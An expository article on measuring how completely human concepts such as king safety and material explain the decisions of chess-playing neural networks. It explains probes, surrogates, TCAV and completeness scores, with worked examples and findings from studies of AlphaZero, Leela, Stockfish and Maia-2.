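# How completely human concepts explain a model's decisions

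## What it means for concepts to explain a decision

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms that people already use. For a chess engine, these include material advantage, piece mobility and king safety. For a program that sorts photographs, they might be stripes, wheels or fur. An explanation's completeness is how much of the network's behaviour these terms account for.

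Chess engines make a good test case because they play far better than any human, and people have spent centuries inventing vocabulary for the game. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained entirely on games against itself, often pushes its h-pawn (the rook's pawn on the king's side) all the way to h6 when the opposing king has castled there. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) gives this as an example of the ideas that engines can reveal and human players overlook. A commentator who sees the engine choose the pawn push over a more natural move might say that it is "for king safety", because the pawn takes squares away from the enemy king. The comment is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in the engine's rating of the two moves comes from the safety of the kings. It could be nearly all of the difference or a tenth of it, with the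 rest coming from open lines, badly placed pieces or something for which chess players have no word. The engine's own output doesn't settle this, since it shows only which move the engine rates higher and by how much.

### Concepts, activations, probes and surrogates

Measuring how much a concept such as king safety explains requires a definition that a computer can evaluate. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as any function, fixed in advance, from the network's input to a number. Its simplest example is the bishop pair, whose function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. King safety takes more code, and the paper uses the function from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine that scored positions with handwritten formulas. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based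 Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for concept-based explanation in general, with values between 0 and 1 so that a concept can be partly present.

On this definition, a concept is a property of the position rather than the network, so it has a value on every board whether or not any engine computes it. It is also one programmer's version of an idea, and McGrath and colleagues warn that no grandmaster's judgement is equivalent to Stockfish's formula. A finding that king safety explains little might therefore apply only to Stockfish's formula for it.

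The network itself turns the board into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. AlphaZero's network has 20 such layers before its outputs, with 16,384 activations at the end of each. An analyst can cut the stack at any layer and write the whole network as

f(x) = g(h(x)),

where x is the position, h is the early part, which produces the activations at the cut, and g is the late part, which turns those activations into the output.

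Two kinds of small model then connect the network to the concepts. A probe predicts the value of a single concept, such as the king-safety score, from the activations h(x). A surrogate predicts the output f(x) from the values of all the concepts in a chosen set, without access to the board. McGrath and colleagues trained probes for well over a hundred concepts. They also fitted a surrogate that estimates AlphaZero's evaluation of a position by taking a weighted sum of six concept values, including king safety, and compressing it into the range from −1 to 1.

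### What an AlphaZero-type agent decides

An agent of this type combines a network with a look-ahead search. The network's value head gives the expected result of the game from the current position, and its policy head gives a probability to each possible move. The search explores continuations, starting with moves to which the policy head gives a high probability, and uses the value head to rate the positions it reaches. The agent then plays the move that the search visited most often. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe this arrangement in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. "The decision" can therefore mean the value, the move probabilities or the move played, and these can disagree. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which an intermediate layer already favoured the winning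 move but the policy head ended up favouring another. In 97% of such puzzles, the value head rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the policy head's choice. A set of concepts that explains one head well could therefore explain the other poorly.

### Reading, recovering and depending

When the commentator says "king safety", a sceptical listener could be asking any of three things.

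To test whether a concept can be read from the activations, researchers compute the king-safety score for many positions, train a probe to predict it from the activations at some layer, and test the probe on positions it has not seen. If the predictions are good, that layer carries information about king safety in a form that a simple model can use. The result depends on the layer. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a network that plays at grandmaster level without search, looking for six concepts such as centre control and knight outposts. In the early layers, their probes were up to 85% accurate. By layer 15 of 18, closer to the choice of move, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift away from human ways of thinking.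 That could be the explanation, but McGrath and colleagues, who saw similar drops for some concepts in AlphaZero, point out that later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

A set of concepts is complete if the model's decision can be recovered from it. For a chess engine, this depends on how often the best possible surrogate could name the engine's move, or how closely it could estimate the engine's evaluation, given only the values of concepts such as material, king safety and mobility. If two positions agree on every concept in the set, but the engine pushes the h-pawn in only one of them, no surrogate can get both right, because it receives the same numbers for each. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) requires the concept values to be a sufficient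 statistic for the model's output, meaning that someone who knows them could not predict the output any better by also seeing the input. Its completeness score is 0 for a set that does no better than chance and 1 for a set that does as well as the model itself.

Completeness in this sense is a property of a whole set of concepts, and it is easy to achieve. A list with one entry for each type of piece on each square, plus castling rights and the network's other inputs, would be complete for AlphaZero because the network has nothing else to work from. Such a list would not count as an explanation, even though each entry has a name. Completeness is more interesting in a fairly short list of terms that players actually use.

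One can test whether king safety explains the decision to push the pawn by making the enemy king safer, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the engine still pushes it. Chess rarely allows such an isolated change. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its own king to check. Removing the chance to capture that queen would also put the king in check and change several other things. One can instead alter the network's activations. Sandmann and colleagues did this in Leela, shifting the activations at one late layer so that the policy put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles in which it had previously dropped the winning move. This is good evidence that the policy head's choices depend on something close to a preference for safe play, but it doesn't measure how much of Leela's play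 one could reconstruct from safety scores.

A good answer to one of these questions can fail to carry over to the others in several ways. For example, a network can encode information without using it, so a probe for king safety may succeed even if king safety has no effect on the move the network chooses. Because of this concern, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) supplemented its probes of an agent for the board game Hex with tests of whether the agent could win by using each concept.

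A set of concepts can also fail to explain a decision even when each concept is relevant to the output. TCAV, a widely used method, finds a direction in a layer's activations that separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it (a concept vector), then counts how often a small step in that direction raises the model's score for a given answer. Yeh and colleagues observe that ten concepts could all do well on this count and still be very insufficient, as a set, for understanding the predictions. In their extreme example, a model's output is the exclusive-or of m independent yes/no concepts, each true half the time. This works like a stairwell light with m switches, any of which reverses it. Someone who knows the position of every switch can tell whether the light is on, but someone who knows all but one can only guess. The completeness of those m − 1 concepts is therefore 0, even though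 the output depends on each of them as strongly as possible.

In the reverse failure, which looks less serious, a concept predicts most of a model's decisions without influencing them. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, imagine a classifier that responds only to whether an animal is black or white. The animals are half cats and half dogs, with 90% of the cats white and 90% of the dogs black. A surrogate given only "cat" or "dog" would reproduce 90% of the classifier's decisions, but replacing a white cat with a white dog would not change the decision. The surrogate's accuracy would fall sharply in a collection with differently coloured pets. Chess concepts are at least as correlated with one another as species and fur colour are here, so a high completeness score for a set that includes king safety cannot by itself show that the engine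 relies on king safety.

### The other meaning of completeness

The word has a different and slightly older use in the same field, which causes some confusion. Attribution methods divide a model's output into contributions from the separate parts of its input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call such a method complete if the contributions add up:

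a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′),

where F(x) is the output for the input at hand and F(x′) is the output for a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image. If a value head gives 0.6 to a position and 0 to the baseline, the contributions have to total 0.6. They describe this as a sanity check on the accounting, which is desirable when the score matters as a number, as with an insurance premium.

Kůr and colleagues distinguish the same two properties for concepts. They use "model completeness" to mean that the concepts suffice to recover the output, and "attribution completeness" to mean that the concepts' contributions sum to it. Neither guarantees the other. Many methods rebuild a layer's activations from the concepts and feed the rebuilt version through the rest of the network. The contributions can then sum exactly to the rebuilt model's output even when that output is far from the original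 model's.

The stairwell light shows the opposite case. When both of its switches are on, the light is off, and the positions of the switches completely determine this. But the output isn't a sum of the switches' separate effects. Starting with both off, turning on either one alone changes the output from 0 to 1, so each switch contributes +1, for a total of 2. Starting with both on, turning off either one alone also changes the output from 0 to 1, so each switch being on contributes −1, for a total of −2. The actual output with both on is 0. Recovery is the relevant sense for measuring how much of an engine's preference chess concepts can account for, because it allows the concepts to interact.

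### True explanations that leave most of it out

The commentator's remark about the h-pawn is true, and a strong player would agree with it, but neither fact is much evidence that it explains the move completely. A listener who thinks king safety is the whole reason will expect the same push wherever the enemy king looks similarly cramped, and will be wrong wherever factors the remark leaves out decide the move.

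Press and Golubev ran an experiment that shows how easily this happens. They took chess positions in which the best move keeps an advantage and a weaker move loses it, and showed language models four later positions from each branch. They asked the models for up to three "motifs", short programs that return true on the good branch and false on the bad one. They then tested the motifs on 24 new positions, including eight near misses, in which play follows the good branch for a while before a weaker move loses the advantage. A motif's score was its accuracy on whichever group it handled worst. With direct prompting, eight models averaged between 3.1% and 17.3%. One motif from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, checked for a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. It fitted the examples but scored zero because it also returned true on every near miss.

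Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute for such a test. When Press and Golubev had titled players choose the better of two explanations, two players judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. Press and Golubev also acknowledge that their own score measures whether a motif separates favourable positions from unfavourable ones, not whether it matches the engine's internal reasoning. A motif could therefore score well because it is sound chess, yet explain very little of what a particular network does.

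## Choosing the decisions, the positions and the concepts

A claim such as "human concepts explain 70% of this engine's decisions" is hard to interpret on its own. The figure depends on which output counts as the decision, which positions the researchers tested and which concepts they allowed. Changing any of these can change the figure a great deal for the same engine.

### Which output to explain

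The value estimate is the easiest output to work with because, like most chess concepts, it is a single number that describes a position. McGrath and colleagues fitted their six-concept surrogate to this output. But the value estimate mostly reflects who is winning. A player who is a queen ahead will be winning after almost any sensible move, so material can predict the value well without helping to choose between two quiet moves.

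The network's top move is closer to what people usually mean by a decision. The surrogate's score is then how often it picks the same move as the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used this measure to compare an early version of AlphaZero with a later one. The measure ignores how good the other moves were, so a surrogate gets no credit for picking a different move that is equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at how each network answered the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. Two of the networks gave about 90% of the probability to a knight move, the Berlin Defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Many players today consider the two replies equally good. The position and every concept value are the same in all four cases, so the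 choice looks like an accident of training.

One can also compare the whole distribution over moves. When Schut and colleagues trained the early version to imitate the later one, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(m) log( p(m) / q(m) ),

where the sum runs over moves m, p is the probability from the network being imitated and q is the imitator's. With a surrogate as the imitator, this penalises one that ranks the network's favourite a close second much less than one that gives it almost no chance. It doesn't record what is at stake, though. The probabilities can look the same in a position where the second choice is just as good and in one where it loses the game.

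Any output that names a move raises a further difficulty. The king-safety score of the current position is the same whichever move a player is considering, so it cannot rank the moves. Sandmann and colleagues dealt with this by computing, for each legal move m, the change

Δc(m) = c(s′) − c(s),

where s is the position before the move and s′ the position after it. This looks only one step ahead. A sacrifice gives up material now for something later, so by this measure it can look like a simple loss of material.

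The engine's move comes from the search and can differ from the network's top-ranked move. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles in which the policy head had dropped the winning move. In 99.4% of them, the search visited the winning move more often than any other. An explanation of the policy head's choice in those positions therefore explains a move that the full engine would rarely play, given enough time to search.

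But the move AlphaZero chooses after searching is harder to explain through concepts. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, and concepts computed on the current board do not describe the positions those simulations reached. It also picked the first 30 plies (single moves by one side) of its training games at random, favouring moves the search had visited often, so even someone who knew everything about a position could not always have predicted the move. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, to capture the intuitive side of AlphaZero's play.

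### Which positions to test

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 human games at random from the chess database ChessBase and computed the concept values and the network's activations for every position in them. After removing duplicate positions, they sampled 100,000 for training, 30,000 for validation (choosing the probes' settings) and 30,000 for testing. They used these sizes for concepts with a continuous range of values, such as mobility. For yes/no concepts, they balanced the data so that half of the positions had the concept. This shrank the training set for some rare concepts, to 50,363 positions in the smallest case.

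Balancing makes sense for a probe, which could otherwise score well on a rare concept by always predicting that the concept is absent. But it would distort a completeness score, because a fork that arises in one position in fifty would appear in half the sample and seem to matter far more often than it does.

Human games suited this study because McGrath and colleagues were comparing networks from many stages of training. Self-play games change as the network improves, so a rise in a probe's accuracy might have come from different positions rather than a different network. The case for self-play games is stronger when the aim is to explain the finished engine. Schut and colleagues preferred them for one of their comparisons because AlphaZero's games are better than human ones and closer to its training data.

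They also found some evidence that human games don't exercise the whole network. Using 17,184 positions, they counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. At layer 19, which they describe as the last layer of the network's main body, they counted 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, even though the raw inputs from AlphaZero's games varied in slightly fewer directions. The difference is only about 5%, and the count includes directions along which the activations barely vary. Still, a score from human games might miss some of what the engine uses in its own games.

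Someone studying how engines' play goes beyond human knowledge might test only positions where an engine and a human would choose different moves. This leaves out routine decisions, such as recapturing a piece, which familiar concepts probably explain best. Schut and colleagues made a similar selection when looking for new concepts, keeping positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, ranked different moves as best.

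Selection of this kind can have a very large effect. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of advice for human players: Stockfish's best move, and the move with the best expected result if a person of the player's strength then plays on. In simulations from randomly chosen positions, the second kind won between about 0.3% and 2.5% more often, depending on the player's rating. To test it with real players, they picked 100 positions in which they expected an advantage of at least 20%, because random positions would have required tens of thousands of games. The design was reasonable for their purpose, but a result from those 100 positions is little evidence about the average position.

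The selection of positions can also favour a particular concept. McGrath and colleagues fitted the value head using only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and they left out every position in which all five differences were zero. They wanted to see what weight each piece received, and those positions wouldn't have helped with that. But piece counts can explain nothing in those positions, so a completeness score computed without them would overstate how much material explains.

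A new kind of position can change the result even when the concepts and the network stay fixed. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.60% to 72.36%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but some of the fall could instead come from the probes, which had seen only standard positions. Probes trained on Chess960 had similar accuracy, at 72.49%, but they had only 40 annotated positions per concept.

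### Which concepts to allow

Most studies of this kind borrow their vocabulary from an old version of Stockfish. Stockfish 8 evaluated a position by combining the results of separate handwritten functions, each of which scored something that a chess player would recognise. McGrath and colleagues used 93 of the values that it makes available. These are variants of 13 basic terms, with separate scores for each side and for the difference between them, and for the middlegame, the endgame and a blend of the two. Their surrogate for the value head used the blended difference for six of the terms:

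| Concept | What the Stockfish 8 function takes into account |
|---|---|
| Material | A set value for each piece, which changes with the phase of the game |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| Mobility | The number of squares that the pieces attack |
| King safety | Attacks on squares near the king, the pawns sheltering it, and penalties such as standing on a side of the board without pawns |
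| Threats | Undefended pieces, pawns that can safely advance to attack something more valuable, and similar dangers |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files |

They also wrote 116 concepts of their own, most of them narrower. These include forks, pins, isolated pawns, open files that both sides contest, and whether the opponent could give checkmate if allowed to move immediately.

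The engine is an old version because Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation functions in version 16.1 and now rely entirely on neural networks. McGrath and colleagues chose version 8 in particular because Sadler and Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019) had already described many differences between its play and AlphaZero's. As recently as 2026, Narayanan and colleagues used ten of the old evaluation terms to describe the positions in which advice helps players most. Stockfish 8 is weaker than today's engines, but this matters little because its functions only have to supply definitions.

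Those definitions involve a good deal of judgement. The threats function detects threats and also assigns each one a value. If its score predicts a network's evaluation poorly, the network might be missing the threats, or it might be detecting the same ones and weighing them differently. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always tell these explanations apart. A narrow concept, such as whether the side to move can capture the queen, mostly avoids the problem. Recent Stockfish networks also separate detecting threats from weighing them. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and the network learns from its training data how much those threats matter. The developers revised these inputs in Stockfish 19, removing redundant ones and adding new ones for pairs of pawns.

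Even "material" has two definitions in the AlphaZero study. The researchers' own version counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, while Stockfish's version adjusts for the position.

Other entries would be unsuitable for measuring completeness, although they do no harm when each concept has its own probe. One of the 13 Stockfish terms is the total evaluation, which combines all the others. A surrogate that used it would explain one engine's evaluation with another's. A group of the custom concepts records whether a capture on a given square happened on the next move of the game. This isn't strictly a property of the position, since two games can reach the same position and continue differently. It also reveals part of what a strong human chose to play, which helps predict what the engine would choose.

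Gaps in a list of concepts are much harder to notice. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, argues that a set of concepts should be complete and minimal, and that with a hand-made list it is unclear which concepts are still missing. Minimality is difficult too, because concepts overlap and several short lists may work equally well. McGrath and colleagues describe their list as a starting point that falls far short of capturing several centuries of chess knowledge. A low completeness score therefore has at least two possible explanations. The engine may be using something players have no word for, or the researchers may have left out something any club player could have named.

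### Why the whole board is a complete explanation

Adding enough concepts will always raise the score to 1. The extreme case is the list mentioned earlier, with one entry for each of the network's inputs. For AlphaZero, that means 7,616 numbers, which cover the current position and the seven before it. The best possible surrogate for this list is a copy of the network, which scores 1. A copy of any other network with the same inputs would also score 1, even if that network played terribly, so we learn nothing about AlphaZero from the score.

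Requiring a short list doesn't prevent this. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function from the position to a number. AlphaZero's value estimate is such a function, so a list containing only that estimate would be complete for the value head.

A basic result in information theory, the data processing inequality, makes the point more general. It applies to a chain X → Z₁ → Z₂, in which Z₂ depends on X only through Z₁, and it states that

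I(X; Z₁) ≥ I(X; Z₂),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In plain words, processing data can lose information but cannot create it. Concept values come from processing the board, so no list of concepts can reveal more about the engine's decision than the board itself does. Nor can adding a concept to a list make it reveal less. If the surrogate can be any function at all, the score can therefore only rise or stay level as the list grows, until it reaches 1.

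Information in this sense doesn't depend on how hard it is to use. McGrath and colleagues point out that an image contains the same information after reversible encryption, although people find the original much easier to understand. A surrogate of limited power may likewise be unable to use information that its inputs contain. Suppose an engine gives a bonus for having both bishops, and the surrogate can only take a weighted sum of its inputs. The locations of the pieces determine whether a player has both bishops, but no weighted sum of them can reproduce the bonus. If either bishop alone earns nothing, each must have a weight of zero, and then the two together also earn nothing. Adding "bishop pair" as a named concept lets the surrogate reproduce the bonus, even though the concept contains no information that wasn't already on the board.

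McGrath and colleagues connect this to predictive V-information, which measures how much an observer can learn using only certain kinds of function. For linear functions, it is proportional to r², the share of the variation that the best linear prediction accounts for.

A completeness score is therefore informative only if people could use the concepts in an explanation and the surrogate is too simple to work out the chess itself. A surrogate as powerful as a strong engine could calculate everything else from a list of piece locations, and a high score would then be evidence of how well the surrogate plays.

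## Finding human concepts inside the network

Before measuring how much of a decision a list of concepts explains, researchers usually check whether the network's activations contain those concepts. They mostly use linear models. If a layer represents "striped" or "in check" in a simple way, a weighted sum of its activations should show whether the concept is present. The probes for AlphaZero only predict concepts from activations, while TCAV, described above, also measures how the output responds when the activations move in the concept's direction.

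### TCAV step by step

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") for image classifiers. One of their examples is whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect photos that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random photos for contrast. For some concepts, 30 photos from an image search were enough.
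2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
4. For each photo x of a zebra, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v. Here h(x) is the activations, as before, and g turns them into the network's score for "zebra". S(x) is the rate at which that score changes as the activations move along v.
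5. Count the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the process with fresh random photos, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

Suppose that a layer has just two activations, a₁ and a₂, and that the zebra score is 2a₁ − a₂². The classifier puts its boundary at 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 1, so the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6). The gradient of the zebra score is (2, −2a₂), which gives

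S = 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−2a₂) = 1.6 − 1.2a₂.

If four zebra photos have a₂ values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, their derivatives are 1.6, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.8. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so the photo with a derivative of 0.4 counts as much as the one with 1.6.

If another batch of random photos tilts the concept vector to (0.6, 0.8), the derivatives become 1.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −2.0, and the score falls to 0.5. A single run can therefore mislead, and even random photos in place of the striped ones would produce a vector and a score. The repeated runs guard against this. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a comparison between the concept's scores and those of random vectors. In one widely used classifier, the "dotted" concept scored highly for zebras at one layer but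 failed the test. Among the texture concepts that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important.

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy, which stayed high only if a network had relied on the picture. For both cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched this test. When 50 people tried to judge from maps of the important pixels whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. These results are reasonable evidence that TCAV can show which of two concepts matters more, at least when the concepts are as distinct as a picture and its caption.

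Related concepts are harder to separate. Nicolson and colleagues show that a vector trained on striped objects may also point towards red ones, and its TCAV score then combines the effects of both. A vector can also depend on location and represent stripes on the left of the picture rather than stripes in general. Vectors for the same concept at different layers generally affect the output differently, so the concept can seem important at one layer and unimportant at another. In a review of earlier work, Nicolson and colleagues list the AlphaZero study among those that would have benefited from checking for mixed concepts and dependence on location.

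### The probes for AlphaZero

In chess, researchers don't need to collect examples by hand, because a function such as Stockfish's king-safety score can label any position. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept, at each layer, and for many saved versions of the network from different stages of training. For concepts with a continuous range of values, the probe's prediction is

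ĉ = w · z + b,

where z is the layer's activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The training procedure chooses w and b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (ĉₙ − cₙ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ| + λ|b|,

where N is the number of training positions and cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n. For yes/no concepts, the probe also compresses its prediction into the range from 0 to 1.

The first term is the average squared error. The rest penalizes the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. With 16,384 weights and at most 100,000 training positions, a probe without a penalty could fit chance patterns in the sample. McGrath and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.003 and 0.01 for continuous concepts and between 0.01 and 0.1 for yes/no concepts. They used validation positions to choose among them.

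They scored the continuous probes on new positions with

r² = 1 − Σ (cₙ − ĉₙ)² / Σ (cₙ − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. If three positions have king-safety scores of −1, 0 and 1 and the probe predicts −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the squared errors total 0.5, the squared differences from the average total 2, and r² is 0.75. For yes/no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.8.

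Two controls help interpret these scores. One is a probe trained on the raw input instead of the activations, which shows how much of the concept a linear model could predict without the network. The other is a probe trained to predict random numbers. Success would have suggested that the method could find anything, but this probe scored zero everywhere. The version that McGrath and colleagues published in 2022 adds a comparison with the network before training.

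The penalty makes the raw-input control weaker than it looks. A weighted sum of the input can give the exact difference in material by adding the usual values of one side's pieces and subtracting those of the opponent's. But this needs about 600 non-zero weights, one for each type of piece on each square for each side, and the penalty discourages using so many. McGrath and colleagues found that their probes could predict the difference only after the network had trained, and predicted it better at later layers. They take this to mean that the network computes the difference and stores it compactly. That seems right, but a low score on the raw input doesn't show that no linear model could calculate the difference from it.

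### What the probes found in 2021 and 2022

From step 64,000 of the million training steps onward, the probes could predict Stockfish 8's total score for a position from layer 10 with an r² above 0.75. Before about 16,000 steps, they could hardly predict it at all. AlphaZero was trained without human games or Stockfish's formula, so it must have learned something similar by playing against itself. Many other concepts followed the same pattern, with rapid improvement beginning around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers choose moves or compute things that the study's list of concepts doesn't cover.

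The probes predicted Stockfish's threats score less accurately than they predicted narrow facts about threats, such as whether a player can capture the queen. They could also predict whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, and their accuracy on this kept rising throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search.

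In well-trained networks, accuracy for threats, material and imbalance peaked at an early layer and then fell sharply. Some other concepts scored near zero at every layer, and pawn concepts were especially likely to score badly.

The penalty may account for some of these low scores. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that has one number for each square and activates the number for the square where a threatened queen stands. A probe could detect the threat perfectly by giving weight to all 64 numbers. But because each weight adds to the penalty, the probe may keep only the weights for the squares where players most often lose their queens. Then r² would be below 1 even though the network contains all the information.

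A network can play perfectly without representing every basic concept in a form that a linear probe can read. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, applied the same kind of probe to networks that play on smaller boards. They searched the whole game tree for chess on a 4×5 board and found that perfect play leads to a draw, which their network reached in almost every game. Yet the probes could barely tell from its activations whether the player to move was in check. On a 6×6 board, probes could detect a material advantage and a threat of mate before the network was trained, which shows why the comparison with an untrained network is useful.

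### Concepts that fade with depth

In 2025, Lomasov and colleagues found that probe accuracy fell with depth for most of their concepts, from as much as 85% to between 50% and 65%. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of a transformer with 270 million parameters, using standard positions from a suite of 1,500 that experts had chosen to illustrate strategic ideas. For the Chess960 tests, players rated above 2200 annotated 240 positions. Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 10–20% when they tested probes for standard chess on these positions, but their detailed results show smaller drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe.

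In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) show that a linear probe can fail to detect information that a layer still contains. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers into 32 and then reconstruct it, which it did almost perfectly. The 32 numbers must therefore have contained nearly everything about the position, including whether White had a queen. But as training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting the queen from these numbers, even though the network's reconstruction of the queen was improving or already perfect. A small neural network used as a probe detected it much better. The decline in Lomasov and colleagues' linear probes could have the same cause.

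Lomasov and colleagues also tried a small neural network as a probe, and its accuracy fell with depth too. But it was less accurate than their best linear method to begin with, reaching 57% to 67% on standard chess, compared with 77% to 86% for concept vectors. A flexible probe needs a lot of data, and theirs had at most 1,500 standard positions, whereas Pálsson and Björnsson used a million. The fall in the network's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts had disappeared.

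### Does a readable concept matter to the engine?

Pálsson and Björnsson also tested whether probe accuracy shows how important a concept is to an engine. They took the neural network that Stockfish 15.1 uses to evaluate positions and retrained it without any positions that contained a given concept. For example, one version never saw a position in which only one side had both bishops. Each restricted version played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the positions. They measured the concept's importance by the loss of playing strength in Elo rating points.

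| Concept missing from training | Loss of strength (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

They invented the last concept because it should be irrelevant, and the loss for it is within the margin of error. Probes on the normal network were most accurate for the queen advantage and least accurate for the dark-square pawns, as one would hope. But they were almost equally accurate for the pair of bishops and the pair of knights, though the bishops mattered about twice as much. Overall, the correlation between accuracy and importance was 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for neural-network probes.

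The correlation was stronger for the drop in accuracy in the network that had never seen the concept, at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural networks. This makes sense, since a probe can often infer that a player has two knights from the locations of the pieces, whether or not the engine uses that fact. Comparing the networks removes some of that accuracy, but it takes a lot of compute because it requires training a new engine for every concept.

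These correlations come from only six concepts, so a correlation needs to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% test of significance. The figures of 0.69 and 0.73 are therefore compatible with no relationship. The measure of importance is also imperfect because, as Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge, removing positions with one concept also removes some information about others. But the contrast between bishops and knights doesn't depend on the correlation, and it is enough to show that a probe's accuracy alone can't rank concepts by importance.

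*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with more recent evidence on a much larger scale. It studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human players' moves and takes the player's rating as an input. The study collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. Linear probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Yet Maia-2 chose the best move in only 14.4% of positions for ratings below 1200, compared with 89.4% for ratings between 1800 and 1999.

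At the ratings where Maia-2 went wrong, 93.7% of its moves failed to deal with the relevant concept, for instance by leaving a threatened piece where it was and undefended. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, separately for each of 71 concepts, accuracy at the lowest ratings rose to 82.8%, so the information was still there in a usable form. They chose positions where the rating makes a difference, so the size of the gap doesn't describe Maia-2's play in general. But the result shows that a network can represent a concept equally well in two cases and act on it in only one.

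### Why these scores do not measure completeness

Completeness depends on how well the concepts predict the network's decision, which a probe doesn't test because it predicts a concept from the network. In Maia-2, the 172 concept values describe the board, so they don't change with the player's rating. A surrogate given all 172 values but not the rating would choose the same move for a beginner and an expert. In every position where Maia-2 chooses different moves for the two, the surrogate would be wrong for at least one of them, however accurate the probes were.

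TCAV does involve the output, but it tests one concept at a time and so cannot show how much the concepts overlap. Suppose an engine's evaluation is the sum of material and mobility, which vary independently and by equal amounts, and an analyst tests ten slightly different definitions of material. Each raises the evaluation, so all ten could have a TCAV score of 1, and probes could read all ten almost perfectly. But none of them contains any information about mobility, so the best possible surrogate built from them would account for only half of the variation in the evaluation. Real concept lists have this problem to some degree, since many of the Stockfish values in the AlphaZero study are variants of the same term.

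TCAV uses only the sign of each effect, so it also treats large and small effects alike. A concept that raises the evaluation by a thousandth of a pawn in every position scores 1, while one that raises it by two pawns in 80% of positions and lowers it slightly in the rest scores 0.8.

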